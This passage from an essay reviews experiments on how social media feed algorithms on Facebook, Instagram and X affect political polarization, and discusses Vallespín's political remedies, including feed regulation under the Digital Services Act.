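### Experiments on feeds and attitudes

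Researchers have tested the effect of feeds more directly by changing what randomly chosen users see and comparing their attitudes with those of other users. Two large experiments took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) reported one in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, and Nyhan and colleagues reported the other in the study of like-minded sources on Facebook. Two more recent papers report experiments on X, formerly Twitter: Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) and Germain Gauthier and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

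| Experiment | Participants in the US | Duration | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months, 2020 | Chronological order replaced the algorithm | No significant effect on polarization of opinions or feelings |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months, 2020 | About a third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable effect on polarization |
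| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 10 days, 2024 | Fewer or more posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms | Feelings towards the other party changed by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | Switching it on moved some opinions to the right; no significant effect on affective polarization |

The Meta experiments count against the simplest version of the argument. Chronological order changed what people saw, and they saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but their attitudes stayed much the same. However, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

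Piccardi and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, using a browser extension that identified hostile political posts with a language model and moved them within the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The researchers compare the size of the change to about three years of the national trend. This is the best experimental support for Vallespín's concern about contempt, and it suggests that the tone of posts matters more than whether they come from one's own side.

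Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine, but users who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. This may also help explain the Meta results, because participants there had used ranked feeds for years before they were switched off.

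None of these experiments can settle Vallespín's claim about representative democracy, because each one changes the feeds of only a few thousand people. A politician who insults opponents because insults spread widely will keep doing so, since nearly all of the audience still has the old feed. Newspapers will still report the insults, and participants will hear about them from other people. If platforms do most of their damage by changing how parties and editors behave, that damage affects both groups in an experiment, and comparing them won't reveal it.

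Short experiments can also exaggerate long-term effects. If a two-point change in ten days continued at the same rate, it would exceed 70 points in a year, which is absurd on a 100-point scale. People may get used to a new tone, or the effect may fade once the feed returns to normal. Parties change over many elections, and no experiment can compare Spain with and without social media over fifteen years.

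Comparisons over longer periods are less exact but address the question more directly. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet and social media least. In a later study of twelve wealthy democracies, which did not include Spain, they found that affective polarization had risen sharply in the United States over four decades but had fallen in others, including Germany and Sweden. Since all these countries adopted the internet, national politics and media must explain much of the difference, though platforms could still have made polarization worse in some of them.

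### Vallespín's remedies

In 2016 Vallespín proposed mainly political remedies. He wanted the parties to agree on a constitutional reform, though he thought this almost illusory in the short term. He was more hopeful about parliament, which had regained importance because no party could govern alone, and he thought this might create a "culture of pacts". He also called for global governance and closer European integration, so that governments could control more of what they promise to control. In 2017 he named education as the biggest challenge, since people need to use digital tools without losing their critical judgement.

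These remedies suit his explanations. If leaders divide the public because they lack answers, giving governments more power over the economy removes one of their motives. Regulating feeds would not remove that motive, although Habermas's demand that the state maintain media fit for reasoned debate could help restore the lost agenda. The European Union's Digital Services Act already obliges the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Experiments by Guess and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues suggest that choosing such a feed would change attitudes little in the short term. Ranking hostile posts lower looks more promising, but someone would have to decide which posts count as hostile, and that would add to the control over circulation that Vallespín distrusts.

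A culture of pacts is difficult to establish because the first party to stop attacking risks losing attention and votes to the others, even if each might prefer a calmer contest. Parties could reduce this risk by acting together, for instance by agreeing on appointments to public bodies before an election, when none of them knows who will govern.
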